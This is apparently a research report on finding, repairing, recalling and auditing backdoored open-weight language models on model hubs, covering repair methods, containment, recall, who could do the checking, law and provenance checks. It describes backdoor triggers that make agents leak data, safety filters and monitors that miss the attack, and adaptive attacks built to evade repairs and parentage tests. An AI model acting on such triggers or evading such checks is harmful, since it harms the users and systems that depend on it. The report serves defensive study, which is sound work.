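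Merging provides most of the protection. In emotion classification, against the attack with several trigger words, merging alone reduced attack success on Llama-2 from 100% to 12.9%, and adding the definitions lowered it further to 3.1%. Someone who downloads the merged weights and runs them without the definitions gets only the protection from merging.

Lethe merges a clean model with the contaminated one, but using the clean model alone would be safer. Merging makes sense only if the suspect model has learned something valuable that the owner's clean data can't teach. The owner should check this by comparing the clean model with the merged one. Lethe changed the accuracy of clean models by less than one percentage point in both tests, so using it on a flagged model that turns out to be clean would probably do little harm.

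Neuron pruning first searches for strings that make the model answer harmful requests, then looks for neurons whose activity changes sharply when one of these strings is present. Finally, it multiplies the weights of those neurons by 0.01, which almost switches them off. About 0.1% of neurons needed this. Across five models, average attack success fell from 65.2% to 2.9% on the strings the search had found and to 2.5% on the original triggers.

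| Method | Access needed | Models tested | Attack success left | Cost to ability | Adaptive attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word edit by Khilar | Suspect, base and several clean fine-tunes | 17 backdoored models below 0.5 billion parameters | 14% on average | Accuracy down from 87% to 82% on average | An attacker who hides the trigger from the scan leaves no correct word to edit |
| Lethe, by Chen and colleagues | Suspect, base and about 10% of the clean training data | Five models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters | Under 7% on classification, up to 16% in chat | Usually under 3 percentage points, but 14 in one test | 9% to 15% left after one attack designed against merging |
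| Critical neuron isolation pruning | Suspect, 50 harmful prompts and 100 ordinary ones | Five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters in the main comparison | 2.9% on average, 9.4% on the worst model | About 3% of performance | The four attacks in the main comparison were not designed to evade it |

Neuron pruning has the lowest average, but it solves a narrower problem. Every trigger in its main tests made a model comply with harmful requests, and the repair restores refusal. Restoring refusal doesn't address a backdoor that inserts a flaw into otherwise good code. The search for triggers also used a threshold equal to 90% of the real trigger's success rate, which the model's owner wouldn't know.

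The adaptive test of Lethe was also modest, covering one kind of backdoor on one classification task. The attacker trained a clean model and subtracted it from the backdoored one, so that the subtraction would partly offset a later merge with a clean model. An attacker who trained against the whole procedure might do better.

The risk from a remaining attack success rate of 2.9% depends on how many times the attacker can try. If attempts are independent, 50 of them have a 77% chance of at least one success. That might be tolerable for a chatbot, but not for an agent that can send out customer records.

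### Suppressing features while the model runs

Parekh's preprint takes the changes that CANARY measures and tries to cancel them during use. Parekh ranks the SAE's features by how much more active they are in the fine-tune than in the base model, then adds a hook, a piece of code that intervenes at one layer each time the model runs. The hook sets the chosen features to zero, which amounts to subtracting their contribution from the hidden state:

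h_new = h − Σⱼ aⱼdⱼ

Here aⱼ is how active feature j is on the current input, and dⱼ is the direction that feature adds to the hidden state. The weights do not change.

In one copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B whose training data was 5% harmful, suppressing 16 features reduced harmful answers from 70% to 10% without changing perplexity. A score for how strongly the model favoured harmful completions fell from +1.78 to −1.96. Suppressing only a small fraction of the identified features worked equally well.

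The 70% is hard to reconcile with the rest of the preprint. Parekh says elsewhere that harm does not appear in generated text until contamination reaches 7.5%, and this model was at 5%. Even with 20% harmful data, amplified generation produced harmful answers to at most 26.7% of prompts. Parekh doesn't explain the difference, but he may have used more provocative prompts here, a broader definition of harm, or a modified way of generating text. If he drew the harm out artificially, the fall to 10% may be little evidence of how often the repaired model would harm a user in ordinary conversation.

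The preprint also doesn't state the number of prompts. If it was 30, as in another of its experiments, 10% would be three harmful answers, and the true rate could be as high as 27%. A fall from 21 harmful answers to three would still be too large to be explained by chance.

Unchanged perplexity shows that the text is still fluent. It does not show whether the medical advice is now correct or whether the model now refuses harmless questions, which is a real possibility when the score moves so far towards refusal.

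The experiment needs a control that suppresses 16 other features of similar strength, because some of the improvement from any intervention may come from merely disturbing the model. In Khilar's tests, editing out a randomly chosen word unrelated to the trigger lowered average attack success from 100% to 65%.

*LLM Forensics*, a study of backdoors that switch a model's language, gives another reason to test features by their effects. SAEs trained at three points within the same layer of the 8-billion-parameter model all found features that detected the trigger perfectly, but only the SAE on the main hidden state gave strong control over the output language. Suppressing its selected features cut French answers from 82% to 3%. One SAE on the attention output also detected the French trigger perfectly, but suppressing its features changed nothing.

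The effect of suppression also depended on the layer's depth. At the last layer tested, the rate of French answers was slightly higher with suppression (77%) than without it (71%). The features there seemed to reflect an output language that was already set. Parekh chose candidate features because their activity had changed, and the fall in harm after suppression is the evidence that at least some of them affect behaviour.

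The best of these results also depended on knowing the trigger. The researchers had included triggered examples in the SAE's training data and used triggered prompts to select the features. When they trained SAEs without the trigger, the best valid suppression at one layer reduced French answers only from 75% to 39%. They also rejected tests in which passing the hidden state through the SAE had already stopped most of the switching, because damage done by the SAE could then be mistaken for an effect of suppressing the features. Anyone repeating Parekh's experiment should include the same check.

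A run-time hook is practical for a hospital or company that serves the model from its own machines. It is a poor repair for a model on a hub, because the file people download is still contaminated. Software that runs quantised models may also not support the hook. An owner could instead remove the feature directions from the weights permanently, but this would remove each whole direction from every input, including any harmless information it carries, whereas the hook subtracts only as much of a feature as is active. The edited model would need its own tests.

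### Restricting what the model can do

Containment works best against harm that requires an action. An agent can leak data only if it has access to the data and a way to send it. Its owner can remove its access to passwords and private files, allow connections only to listed addresses and make important tools read-only. The software around the model has to enforce these limits, because a contaminated model may not follow instructions in its prompt.

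Closing the network is not enough. Boisvert and colleagues point out that an attacker could use the same kind of backdoor to delete data, change permissions or send email through a connection the company has approved. The owner should consider the worst possible use of each permission.

General-purpose safety filters did little to stop the attack in the same study, which tested two of them on agents that had learned it from poisoned web pages and tool outputs. On the web tasks, attack success was 92% without a filter, 85% with LlamaFirewall and 93% with Granite Guardian. On the tool tasks, it was 100% with or without a filter. A leak can look like a normal call to a logging service, so a filter that checks the call in isolation has little basis for flagging it.

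Monitoring hidden states produced too many false alarms. The *Watch the Weights* monitor flagged every triggered task, but also 97% of harmless tool tasks and all the harmless web tasks, because the traffic used to set its normal range differed from the test traffic. An operator would soon have ignored it or turned it off. A company that uses such a monitor has to calibrate it on its own ordinary traffic, which must not contain the trigger.

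Containment can't do much when a model's answers are themselves harmful. Someone who reads bad medical advice is at risk whether or not the model has tools. If the owner can't replace such a model immediately, it should stop answering questions on the affected subject, or an expert should check every answer before anyone acts on it.

### Recalling a model that others have downloaded

A takedown stops new downloads from one address but leaves copies on users' disks and on other hubs. For example, a malicious GGUF model remained on Ollama in November. A recall has to find these copies, starting with the model's hash, which other hubs and companies can search for in their own storage.

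When a hub withdraws a model, it should leave a notice at the old address instead of a missing page. The notice should include the repository's name, the affected commits, the hash of every file, a description of the harm and advice on what to do. If a file contained malware, users should treat the computer as compromised, not just delete the model. If the harm was in the weights, users need to know which past outputs to review, such as code the model wrote.

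The hub can also write to people who downloaded the model while logged in. It can't identify the others, and users who pinned a version won't notice a change to the repository. A loader could check each file's hash against a list of recalled files and warn the user before opening a match, but this would miss models kept on machines without internet access.

Hashes can't identify derived models, because fine-tuning, merging or quantising a model changes the file. The hub has to find derived models through lineage records or by comparing weights, then decide what to do about them before anyone has tested them all. The repair experiments also provide evidence about which derived models are likely to inherit a backdoor.

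| Kind of copy | What the experiments suggest | Sensible first response |
|---|---|---|
| Same file under another name | The hash is identical, so the contamination is too | Withdraw it |
| Quantised copy | Rounding to four bits lowered average attack success only from 65% to 52% across five models | Suspend it, then test |
| Later fine-tune on clean data | Attack success usually stayed above 90%, with some large exceptions | Suspend it, then test |
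| Merge with a clean model | One attack fell to between 2% and 13% on three models | Warn users and test it soon |

The people who uploaded these descendants may have done nothing wrong. A label such as "derived from a recalled model, not yet tested" warns users without accusing the uploader. It also gives the uploader a reason to help with testing, because the label would be removed if the model passed.

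Publishing the trigger lets every user test their own copy and filter their prompts, but it also lets attackers exploit copies that are still running. It is sensible to tell hubs, known large users and the publishers of derived models first, then release the trigger publicly after they have had a short, fixed time to act. If attackers are already using it, there is little reason to wait.

CVE numbers, the existing identifiers for software flaws, are an awkward fit for contaminated weights. They work well for flaws like the one in Transformers, where a known product has affected versions and a fixed one. They could probably also cover a poisoned release from an established developer, since the backdoor that an attacker planted in the Linux compression tool XZ Utils in 2024 received one. But a merged model from an anonymous uploader may have no vendor to confirm the problem and no fixed version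 to recommend, and the same weights may circulate under a dozen names. Even if somebody assigned a number, users would still need the list of hashes and known descendants to check whether they were affected.

### Testing the repair and closing the case

A repaired model should be given a harder test than the one that revealed its contamination, because whoever repaired it knows which trigger and prompts to fix. The following suggested protocol combines the checks above.

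1. Before starting the repair, set the pass marks and put aside prompts that the repairer won't see.
2. Test the exact file that people will run, including any quantised version, with its own template. Include a hook or prompt filter only if every user will have it.
3. Run at least 300 of the unseen prompts with the confirmed trigger, and more with variants of it. Search the repaired model for new triggers and test those too.
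4. Run the same prompts without a trigger. Compare the harmful answers and the refusals of harmless requests with those of the base model.
5. Measure ability on the model's real job, including ordinary requests that contain the trigger's words.
6. Apply the same repair to a clean fine-tune and to a copy with a different planted backdoor, to see what the repair damages and misses.
7. Fine-tune the repaired model briefly on ordinary data and repeat step 3, in case the behaviour returns when somebody trains it further.
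8. Ask a second person to repeat steps 3 to 5.

If a model shows no harmful behaviour in 300 triggered prompts, its true rate on similar prompts is probably below 1%. This is stricter than Khilar's limit of 10%. At a 10% rate, an attacker with ten independent attempts would succeed at least once about 65% of the time. An agent with access to money or private data needs a limit below 1%, and therefore more test prompts.

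A lower detector score should not count towards passing a repaired model. CANARY's score falls after feature suppression partly because the hook removes some of the change that the score measures, whereas Khilar's scan can still report a trigger that no longer works. Both can suggest where to test, but the model should pass or fail on its behaviour after the repair.

An owner can close a case as withdrawn once no machine under their control runs a file on the recall list and a replacement has passed the usual checks. Before a hub closes such a case, it has to disable every copy it knows of, post the notice, tell other hosts and either test or label the known descendants.

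A case should close as repaired only if the new version passes the whole protocol and the old one has been through the same recall. If the owner is relying on a hook, a filter or reduced permissions, the case stays open with a named person responsible and a review date. A closed case should reopen if someone finds a new trigger or a descendant model shows the same behaviour.

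## Who could do the checking

Five kinds of organisation could test third-party models before people rely on them: the hub, the base model's developer, the organisation deploying the model, an independent auditor and a government institute. As far as their public documents show, none of them routinely tests ordinary uploads for behaviour hidden in the weights.

| Candidate | Access | Skill | Cost | Conflict of interest |
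|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | Every public file, its history, the uploader's account and download records | Strong on files, unproven on weights | Computing time across millions of repositories | Warnings may drive uploaders away, and the hub's owner may publish models too |
| Base developer | Original weights, training data and training settings | Strong on its own models | Staff time spent on other people's uploads | Popular copies spread its model, while unofficial copies compete with its paid services |
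| Deployer | The exact file, plus its own prompts, tools and traffic | Anything from none to expert | Every company repeats the same work | It wants to launch, and gains little by publishing what it finds |
| Independent auditor | Public weights, and anything else only with consent | Few people have done this work | Fees for each audit | It depends on whoever pays |
| Government institute | Public weights, and sometimes confidential information | Research expertise | Public money | It may concentrate on rival countries' models |

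### The hub

Of the five, only Hugging Face can stop distributing a file to everyone at once. According to its *Malware Scanning* page, it already runs every file through a malware scanner at each commit. If the scanner finds a problem, visitors see a warning and the company advises the repository's owner to remove the file. That advice suits an honest owner who has passed on an infected file by accident, but an attacker will ignore it. A file with no badge may still be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed.

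Outside companies add their own checks, and VirusTotal (2025), a malware-checking service, announced a partnership with Hugging Face in October 2025. All these tools look for dangerous code. Hugging Face's page on JFrog, *Third-party scanner*, notes that code inside a model file is often harmless, which gives the company a reason to warn users before it deletes anything. Hugging Face leaves much of the judgement to users. Its *Pickle Scanning* page suggests loading models from people and organisations they trust, which doesn't help someone choosing between unfamiliar accounts.

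Hugging Face's rules give it ample power to remove a model. ConductAtlas, which archives companies' policies, reproduces the relevant clause in *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*. The clause bans malicious code and content designed to damage systems or gain unauthorised access to them, and says both are "subject to immediate action". According to ConductAtlas, Hugging Face can also suspend or close the account. A model trained to write exploitable code would probably break this rule. It is less clear whether a model trained to give bad medical advice would, since it contains no malicious code and attacks no system.

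Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022) allow the company to remove content at its sole discretion but do not require it to. Users download at their own risk, and the service comes "as is". For a free service, the terms limit the company's liability to $50, except in cases such as fraud or gross negligence.

Hugging Face's reporting procedure is also poorly suited to a suspected backdoor. According to its *Moderation* page, reporting a repository opens a public discussion. Attackers can read it, and so can the uploader, who could then replace the file before anyone has examined the original.

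Two disputes in 2026 suggest that the hub acts mainly after outsiders complain. In a letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress, Senator Maggie Hassan asked how Hugging Face reviewed image-editing tools before making them public. She cited a finding by the watchdog AI Forensics that only 3% of nearly 500 hosted tools showed signs of output moderation, and a reported statement by Hugging Face that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform was not technically possible. Finding a hidden trigger in a set of weights is harder than filtering prompts or scanning outputs. In November, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported that the company had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks while many similar ones stayed up.

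Hugging Face has a more ambitious security service called Nightwatch. Clubic's *Après l'attaque par des agents IA, Hugging Face a lancé un redoutable* describes how it monitors employees' use of the hub and raises an alarm if, for example, someone makes a private dataset public minutes after logging in from another country. It could catch an attacker who takes over an honest uploader's account, but it does not test models. Only Enterprise customers can buy it, because constant AI monitoring takes a lot of computing.

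### Nvidia's planned purchase of the hub

In September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. When Clubic interviewed Jeff Boudier, Hugging Face's head of product and growth, in early December, the companies had not yet completed the deal. Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?* gives the first half of 2027 as the expected date and relays a Reuters report that the US Justice Department is examining the purchase. Officials have asked whether it would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI". The resignation of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and a strong supporter of open models, has added to the uncertainty, according to Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?*

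The main concern for model checking is that, once the deal closes, Hugging Face would be deciding whether to flag its owner's models and those of its owner's competitors. Nvidia calls itself the largest contributor of open models and data to the hub, with more than 500 models. It has promised that the hub will stay open to every model builder and has said its engineers can help improve safety and model evaluation. It hasn't promised that someone independent will decide disputed flags.

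Both companies also signed an open letter in July arguing against broad restrictions on open-weight models. Business Standard's *Nvidia's $12.9 billion Hugging Face bet is about more than AI models* reports that the signatories accepted the need for targeted safeguards. The two companies might therefore support tests on popular models while opposing a rule that every upload must pass a test first.

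More money for safety work is a benefit of the deal, and some of that work has begun. On 1 December, Nvidia and Microsoft released Model Risk Bench, a free set of tests and training methods to which Hugging Face is contributing. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* describes it as a way for developers to find and reduce weaknesses in their models. This would help developers who want safer models, but a malicious uploader would not run it. The published description also does not mention hidden triggers.

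Microsoft also runs Foundry, a catalogue through which companies choose and use models, and scans "high-visibility models" there for malware. It presented its backdoor scanner as research and recommended using it as one defence among several, but did not announce that it runs the scanner on Foundry's models. A catalogue is a sensible place to start checking, since its owner can refuse to list untested models.

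### The base developer and the deployer

A base model's developer could save every other checker a lot of work by publishing hashes of the official files, confirming whether a suspect copy's template matches the original, and training the clean fine-tunes that several detectors need. It has much less reason to test strangers' uploads, and no control over them. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a developer can withdraw a closed model after finding a fault, but has no reliable way to stop people using copies of an open one.

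Developers rarely test even what others could do to their models. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported trying harmful fine-tuning before release. Such a test estimates how dangerous an altered copy could become, but it can't show whether a particular copy on the hub is contaminated.

The deployer has the strongest reason to check, because a contaminated model would harm its customers and systems. It is also the only candidate that knows which tools the model will control and what its users will ask. But a small company may have nobody who can run a detector, and deployers would repeat each other's work. If 1,000 companies each spend two days testing the same model, they use 2,000 working days on something one team could have done in two. A company that finds a problem can also choose another model and tell nobody,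 which leaves the other 999 exposed.

### Independent auditors and government institutes

Outside researchers found most of the known malicious files on Hugging Face. HiddenLayer exposed the fake Privacy Filter, Pluto Security traced the Qwen2 miners, ReversingLabs found the broken pickle files and the Malspark project found the poisoned GGUF templates. None of them needed the uploader's permission, because the files were public. Many such researchers work for companies that sell security products, so they gain from dramatic discoveries and have less reason to publish a long list of models in which they found nothing. All four cases involved code or templates, so they provide little evidence of how well outsiders would detect contamination in weights.

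Government institutes have researched contamination more than they have checked models for it. The UK AI Security Institute helped run the poisoning experiments by Souly and colleagues, and the US government funded TrojAI. Their published evaluations of open-weight models have covered other risks. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a report in late September 2026 on the hacking ability of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. CAISI's 2025 evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek covered jailbreaks, censorship and how easily attackers could hijack agents built on its models.

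Neither institute appears to have published a backdoor test of a third-party copy, though they may have done such work privately. An institute also has political reasons to choose some models over others, and both of CAISI's reports concern Chinese developers. Semgrep argues that companies should worry about every model whose lineage they can't understand, whichever country it came from. That would include an anonymous American's merge of two American models.

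### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, somebody who modifies such a model also becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

Hardly any fine-tuner will reach that level. Alibaba trained its Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens. Full fine-tuning takes about as much computing per token as the original training, so a fine-tuner would need about six trillion tokens to reach the threshold. A dataset of 10,000 examples with 1,000 tokens each has ten million tokens, or one 600,000th of that amount. If the fine-tuner can't find out how much computing the original training took, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²³ operations instead. For a model with seven billion weights, that is still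 roughly 800 billion tokens. A backdoor can be a change far too small to reach either threshold.

The Act also exempts some providers of open models from preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. To qualify, a provider must release the weights, architecture and instructions for use under a free and open-source licence, and not charge for the model. The provider still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable ones, whose providers must also carry out adversarial testing and protect the model against cyberattack. Those duties apply to the provider's own model and don't require anyone to check the thousands of copies that other people alter.

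The Act will apply to some people who build on downloaded models. Its rules for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, call for measures against data poisoning and model poisoning where appropriate. Those rules do not apply yet, and when they do, they will cover only a small part of what people use open-weight models for.

For hubs, the relevant EU law is the Digital Services Act. A hosting service has to give people a way to report illegal content, and it can become liable if it knows about such content and leaves it up. The Act also prevents governments from imposing a general duty to monitor what users upload. Malware is an easy case under these rules, but a hub that receives a detector's score for a suspicious fine-tune doesn't yet know that the model contains anything illegal.

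California's two audit bills, in their 2025 form, would not fill the gap. SB 813 would let approved private bodies certify AI models and would give developers of certified models some protection in injury lawsuits. A fine-tuner could seek certification but wouldn't have to. AB 1405 would make AI auditors enrol with a state agency and follow rules of conduct, but would not itself require anyone to have a model audited.

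The usefulness of Illinois's SB 315 here depends on whom it counts as a developer. If its audit duty applies only above a threshold of computing power or revenue, it covers the large companies that release base models but not a person who fine-tunes one for under $100. Even a thorough audit of a base model cannot detect changes somebody makes afterwards.

### The case for independent auditors

Semgrep made the case in July 2026, arguing that there is no way to take a model apart and see what it does. A good benchmark score is a poor substitute, since an uploader can train a model to pass. Semgrep also cites a 1984 lecture by the computer scientist Ken Thompson, who described a compiler (a program that turns source code into software) altered to insert a backdoor into whatever it built, including later versions of itself. Reading the source code would not have revealed the backdoor. A model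 can likewise inherit behaviour from an earlier model that its latest uploader never examined.

Semgrep concludes that AI needs outside checkers like those software already has, such as code auditors, penetration testers and the organisations that assign CVE numbers. Software buyers don't rely on a vendor to certify its own product. Every candidate above except the auditor distributes models, makes them, wants to use them or answers to a government. Semgrep sells software-security tools, so it may profit if companies take this advice, but its reasoning doesn't depend on who offers it.

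The argument for auditors is in tension with Semgrep's claim that nobody can reliably detect backdoors, because an auditor would have to use the same unreliable tests as everyone else. To address this, Semgrep says developers should open their data, filtering and training to inspection. An established developer might agree, but an anonymous uploader who has poisoned a model never will, so an auditor checking third-party copies would have to rely mostly on examining the weights.

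A few firms can't audit three million models. Casper and colleagues list evaluating even thousands of models as an unsolved problem, because models differ in architecture, new ones keep arriving and some tests need a lot of computing. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that file scanning has already scaled to millions of models. Auditors could leave files to automated scanners and choose which models' weights to check first, since that work is slow. Keeping up with the most-used models would mean auditing about ten new ones a week. Most obscure models would stay unaudited, and their pages should make that clear.

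A Hugging Face account requires little more than an email address and a username, so an auditor often has nobody to question, and a banned attacker can return under another name. This anonymity hinders punishment more than testing, because anyone can download the weights and test them without the uploader's help. A hub could let uploaders identify themselves privately to an auditor in return for a label on the model's page, while keeping their public pseudonyms. An attacker could get round this with a stolen identity, but that would be harder to get than a new username.

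Suppose, for illustration, that an audit costs $10,000. A hobbyist who spent $100 on a fine-tune would never pay that, so compulsory audits would leave Hugging Face to large companies. The people who benefit from the audits could pay instead. Ten audits a week would cost $5.2 million a year, or about 0.04% of what Nvidia agreed to pay for Hugging Face. If one in a hundred of the 200,000 companies that use the hub split the cost, each would pay $2,600. A common fund would also stop uploaders from choosing a lenient auditor, although auditors might then be more lenient with the fund's largest contributors.

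The objection that audits rely on weak tests is largely right. An adaptive attacker can keep adjusting a model until it passes the published detectors. Private test prompts and a changing choice of detectors would make this harder, but nobody knows how often today's methods would catch a determined attacker. This is a reason to pay auditors to investigate flags and publish evidence, which they can do now, and a reason against making a clean audit a legal condition for uploading a model.

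**False assurance.** A pass from a weak audit could do more harm than no audit. Suppose 50 models in 10,000 contain a backdoor, and an audit catches 60% of them with no false alarms. Of the 9,970 models that pass, 20 still contain a backdoor, so a pass lowers the risk from 0.5% to 0.2%. If companies then use those models more than about two and a half times as much, total exposure to backdoors rises. An auditor can limit the damage by clearing a model only for stated threats, but many users will still see only a green tick. A hub that displays the result should therefore avoid the words "safe" and "verified".

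### A proposed division of work

The proposed arrangement in the table below assigns each task to the candidate with the best access, unless that candidate would be judging its own products or its owner's. For example, a hub can screen weights, but someone else should confirm the flags. Government institutes would test the auditors, because an auditor can't credibly measure its own miss rate.

| Task | Who should do it | Who has to do it now |
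|---|---|---|
| Scan files and templates after every change | Hub | No one, though Hugging Face scans files by choice |
| Publish official hashes and a set of clean fine-tunes | Base developer | No one |
| Screen the weights of widely used copies and a random sample | Hub | No one |
| Confirm or reject a flag | Independent auditor, paid from a common fund | No one |
| Plant backdoors to measure how many the auditors catch | Government institute | No one |
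| Test the model with its intended prompts, tools and permissions | Deployer | No one yet; builders of high-risk systems in the EU will have a related duty |
| Remove a model confirmed as malicious | Hub | In the EU, a hub that knows the content is illegal and leaves it up risks liability |
| Warn earlier downloaders and other hubs | Hub, using the auditor's evidence | No one |

The last column covers only the rules described above. A company may still face a lawsuit or a data-protection fine if a contaminated model harms someone, and that threat gives deployers some reason to test. It gives little reason to an anonymous uploader, or to a hub whose terms cap its liability at $50.

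## What a provenance-auditing regime would require

An auditor of third-party models must establish three things: whether the files are the ones the publisher released, whether the publisher's account of how the model was made is true, and whether the model behaves safely. Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the others. For example, an attacker can poison a model, name its parent models truthfully, then sign and upload it, and users will download exactly the files the attacker released.

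### What a signature proves

To sign a model, the publisher hashes the model's files and signs the list of hashes with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the private key's holder signed the list and that no file on it has changed.

Private keys are hard to protect, and anyone who steals one can sign anything with it. Sigstore, a software signing system, avoids long-lived keys. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), it ties a short-lived key to an account the publisher already has and checks signatures against a public log called Rekor. The log could also help with a recall, because investigators who identify a malicious account can look up what else it signed.

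The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a signing format for models, which works with Sigstore's short-lived keys or a publisher's own keys. Nvidia uses this format to sign the models in its NGC catalogue, but *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that checking the signature when a server downloads a model is still a manual step. We found no 2026 count of signed models on Hugging Face, or figure for how many users check signatures.

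The signature also has to cover the whole repository. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack on models whose publishers sign the weights but not the templates and metadata. Signing everything and checking it each time the model runs would prevent the attack but, according to the paper, publishers on open hubs rarely do this. Even a complete signature protects only against tampering by outsiders. The owner of the Mir2k account, who rewrote two chat templates days after uploading them, could have signed the new versions too.

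*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that every altered copy of a model needs a new signature. The base developer's signature therefore cannot be used to verify a third party's altered version.

Attestations and bills of materials also record how a model was made. An attestation is a signed statement bound to the artefact's exact bytes. In-toto provides a format for such statements, and SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) specifies what they should contain, including who ran the build, with what instructions and from which inputs. A bill of materials lists what went into the model. CycloneDX and SPDX, the two main formats for software bills of materials, can now describe models and datasets as well.

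| Record | What it holds | What a dishonest publisher can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | A number computed from the file's bytes | Publish the correct hash of a poisoned file |
| Signature | A list of hashes tied to a key or account | Sign a poisoned model |
| Attestation | A signed statement of who made the model, how and from what | Sign a false statement |
| Bill of materials | The models, datasets and software that went in | Leave an ingredient out |

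### Rebuilding a quantised copy

A claim that a model is a quantised version of an official one is easy to test in principle, because an auditor can quantise the same official weights and compare the files. Software distributions already do something similar. Independent rebuilds reproduce over 96% of the packages in Debian, a version of Linux, byte for byte.

*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face for the information such a rebuild needs. Two had no GGUF weights. None of the other 198 recorded the build environment, which includes the compiler and the type of processor. The GGUF format has no field for this, so the metadata could not have met the requirement. The model cards could have supplied the missing information, but only 19 named the release of llama.cpp that made the file.

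Some of these files can be rebuilt, despite the zero. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight files from four Qwen repositories by one publisher. Using only the model cards, they matched one file. After adding two missing details, they matched seven of the eight on an ordinary x86 processor.

The two details were the precision the publisher had chosen for each tensor and a compiler setting that determines whether the computer rounds a × b + c once or twice. The rounding difference is tiny, but it can change the scale the quantiser picks for a block of weights, and therefore the stored numbers. Fixing the setting raised perplexity by 0.06% in the one configuration tested, which was too small a change to distinguish from chance.

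Many quantised models also depend on a calibration file, which records how much each weight matters on sample text. Liu and Tsai couldn't recreate this file exactly, even from the same text. When they used their own version, 141 of 335 tensors changed. A publisher would therefore have to supply the original calibration file and its hash.

Until publishers record these details, a mismatch doesn't prove tampering. A looser comparison that allows for ordinary rounding differences can miss tampering. In Liu and Tsai's tests, small random changes to about 0.2% of the weights could be mistaken for rounding differences, and a targeted edit went undetected.

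An exact match proves that the quantised file came from the stated source, but not that the source is clean. If an attacker has prepared full-precision weights that become malicious only when quantised, as in *Mind the Gap*, an auditor who repeats the quantisation will get the same malicious file.

### The gate in "Attesting LLM Pipelines"

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate that examines an artefact before a company trains, fine-tunes or deploys with it. The publisher supplies six claims about training as signed in-toto statements and six about the release in a CycloneDX bill of materials. This report adds the checks in the last column below to show which claims an outsider could test.

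| Claim | What the publisher states | How an auditor could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Training: data | Datasets, versions and sampling rules | Read the data, if the publisher supplies it |
| Training: code | Scripts, configuration and commits | Read the code and retrain |
| Training: software environment | Library versions and base image | Retrain in the same environment |
| Training: hyperparameters | Optimiser, learning rates, batch size and random seeds | Retrain and compare |
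| Training: hardware | Type of accelerator and driver versions | Ask for a hardware attestation |
| Training: the run | Times, checksum of the logs and hashes of the output | Match the output hashes to the download |
| Release: identity | Name, version, hash and, optionally, signer | Check the hash and signature |
| Release: format | Safe file formats, with unsafe ones such as pickle ruled out | Inspect the files |
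| Release: embedded code | Whether the model comes with its own code | Inspect the files |
| Release: scans | Results and tool versions | Repeat the scans |
| Release: evaluation | Results of basic tests | Repeat the tests |
| Release: permissions | Network, file and GPU access needed | Run the model with only those permissions |

Anyone who downloads the model can test the release claims. Most of the training claims cannot be tested without the publisher's help, and a signature shows only who made those claims.

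The gate checks the evidence, scans the files and then allows, quarantines or blocks the artefact. In the paper's example, a team downloads a checkpoint with no identified signer, in a format that can run code when it loads. The gate quarantines it and records what is missing and how to fix it, for instance by converting the file to a safe format. If the company also test-loads the file in isolation, an unexpected process or network connection can cause the gate to block the file instead.

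This is a position paper without results, but Tan and colleagues plan to measure the gate's coverage, delays and demands on staff. They count an attack step as covered if at least one policy reacts to it, so a gate that quarantined every model would score 100%. Quarantine could easily become the normal outcome because most models on Hugging Face have no documented parentage. The planned count of false positives on clean artefacts will therefore be more informative than the coverage score.

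The gate would have stopped the pickle malware described earlier, but a poisoned model in a safe format with complete, well-formed claims could pass. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that static analysis cannot fully detect subtle backdoors and leave those to additional tests.

### Testing whether one model descends from another

An auditor can test a claim about parentage without the publisher's help if both sets of weights are public. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that the hidden units in a layer have no natural order. Training starts from random numbers, so unit 50 in one model is no more likely to resemble unit 50 in an unrelated model than any other unit in that layer. After fine-tuning, unit 50 usually still resembles unit 50 in the parent model. The test has four steps.

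1. Take the same layer from both models and compare the weights of every hidden unit in one with those of every unit in the other.
2. Pair the units so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. Measure how closely the pairing follows the original order (1 with 1, 2 with 2 and so on).
4. Calculate the probability of so close a match between unrelated models, and combine the results from all layers.

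Twenty-one models with the Llama-7B architecture formed 210 pairs, 69 of them related. The test gave all 69 related pairs p-values that the computer rounded to zero (below about 10⁻³⁰⁷). One of the related models had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, starting from its parent's weights. An auditor can therefore set a very strict threshold. If the test's assumptions hold, comparing a base model with all 3.27 million repositories on Hugging Face at a threshold of one in a trillion would produce about 0.000003 false matches on average.

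An uploader can defeat this version by shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning, which leaves the model's answers unchanged. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a more robust test. It pairs the units twice, once with each of two weight matrices that an attacker has to shuffle in the same way to keep the model working, and checks whether the pairings agree. This test still identified a fine-tuned model after the team had retrained any one of the model's 32 feed-forward blocks from scratch. Its false positive rate is less certain, because it has no mathematical guarantee and was estimated from only 141 pairs of unrelated models, too few to support a threshold of one in a trillion.

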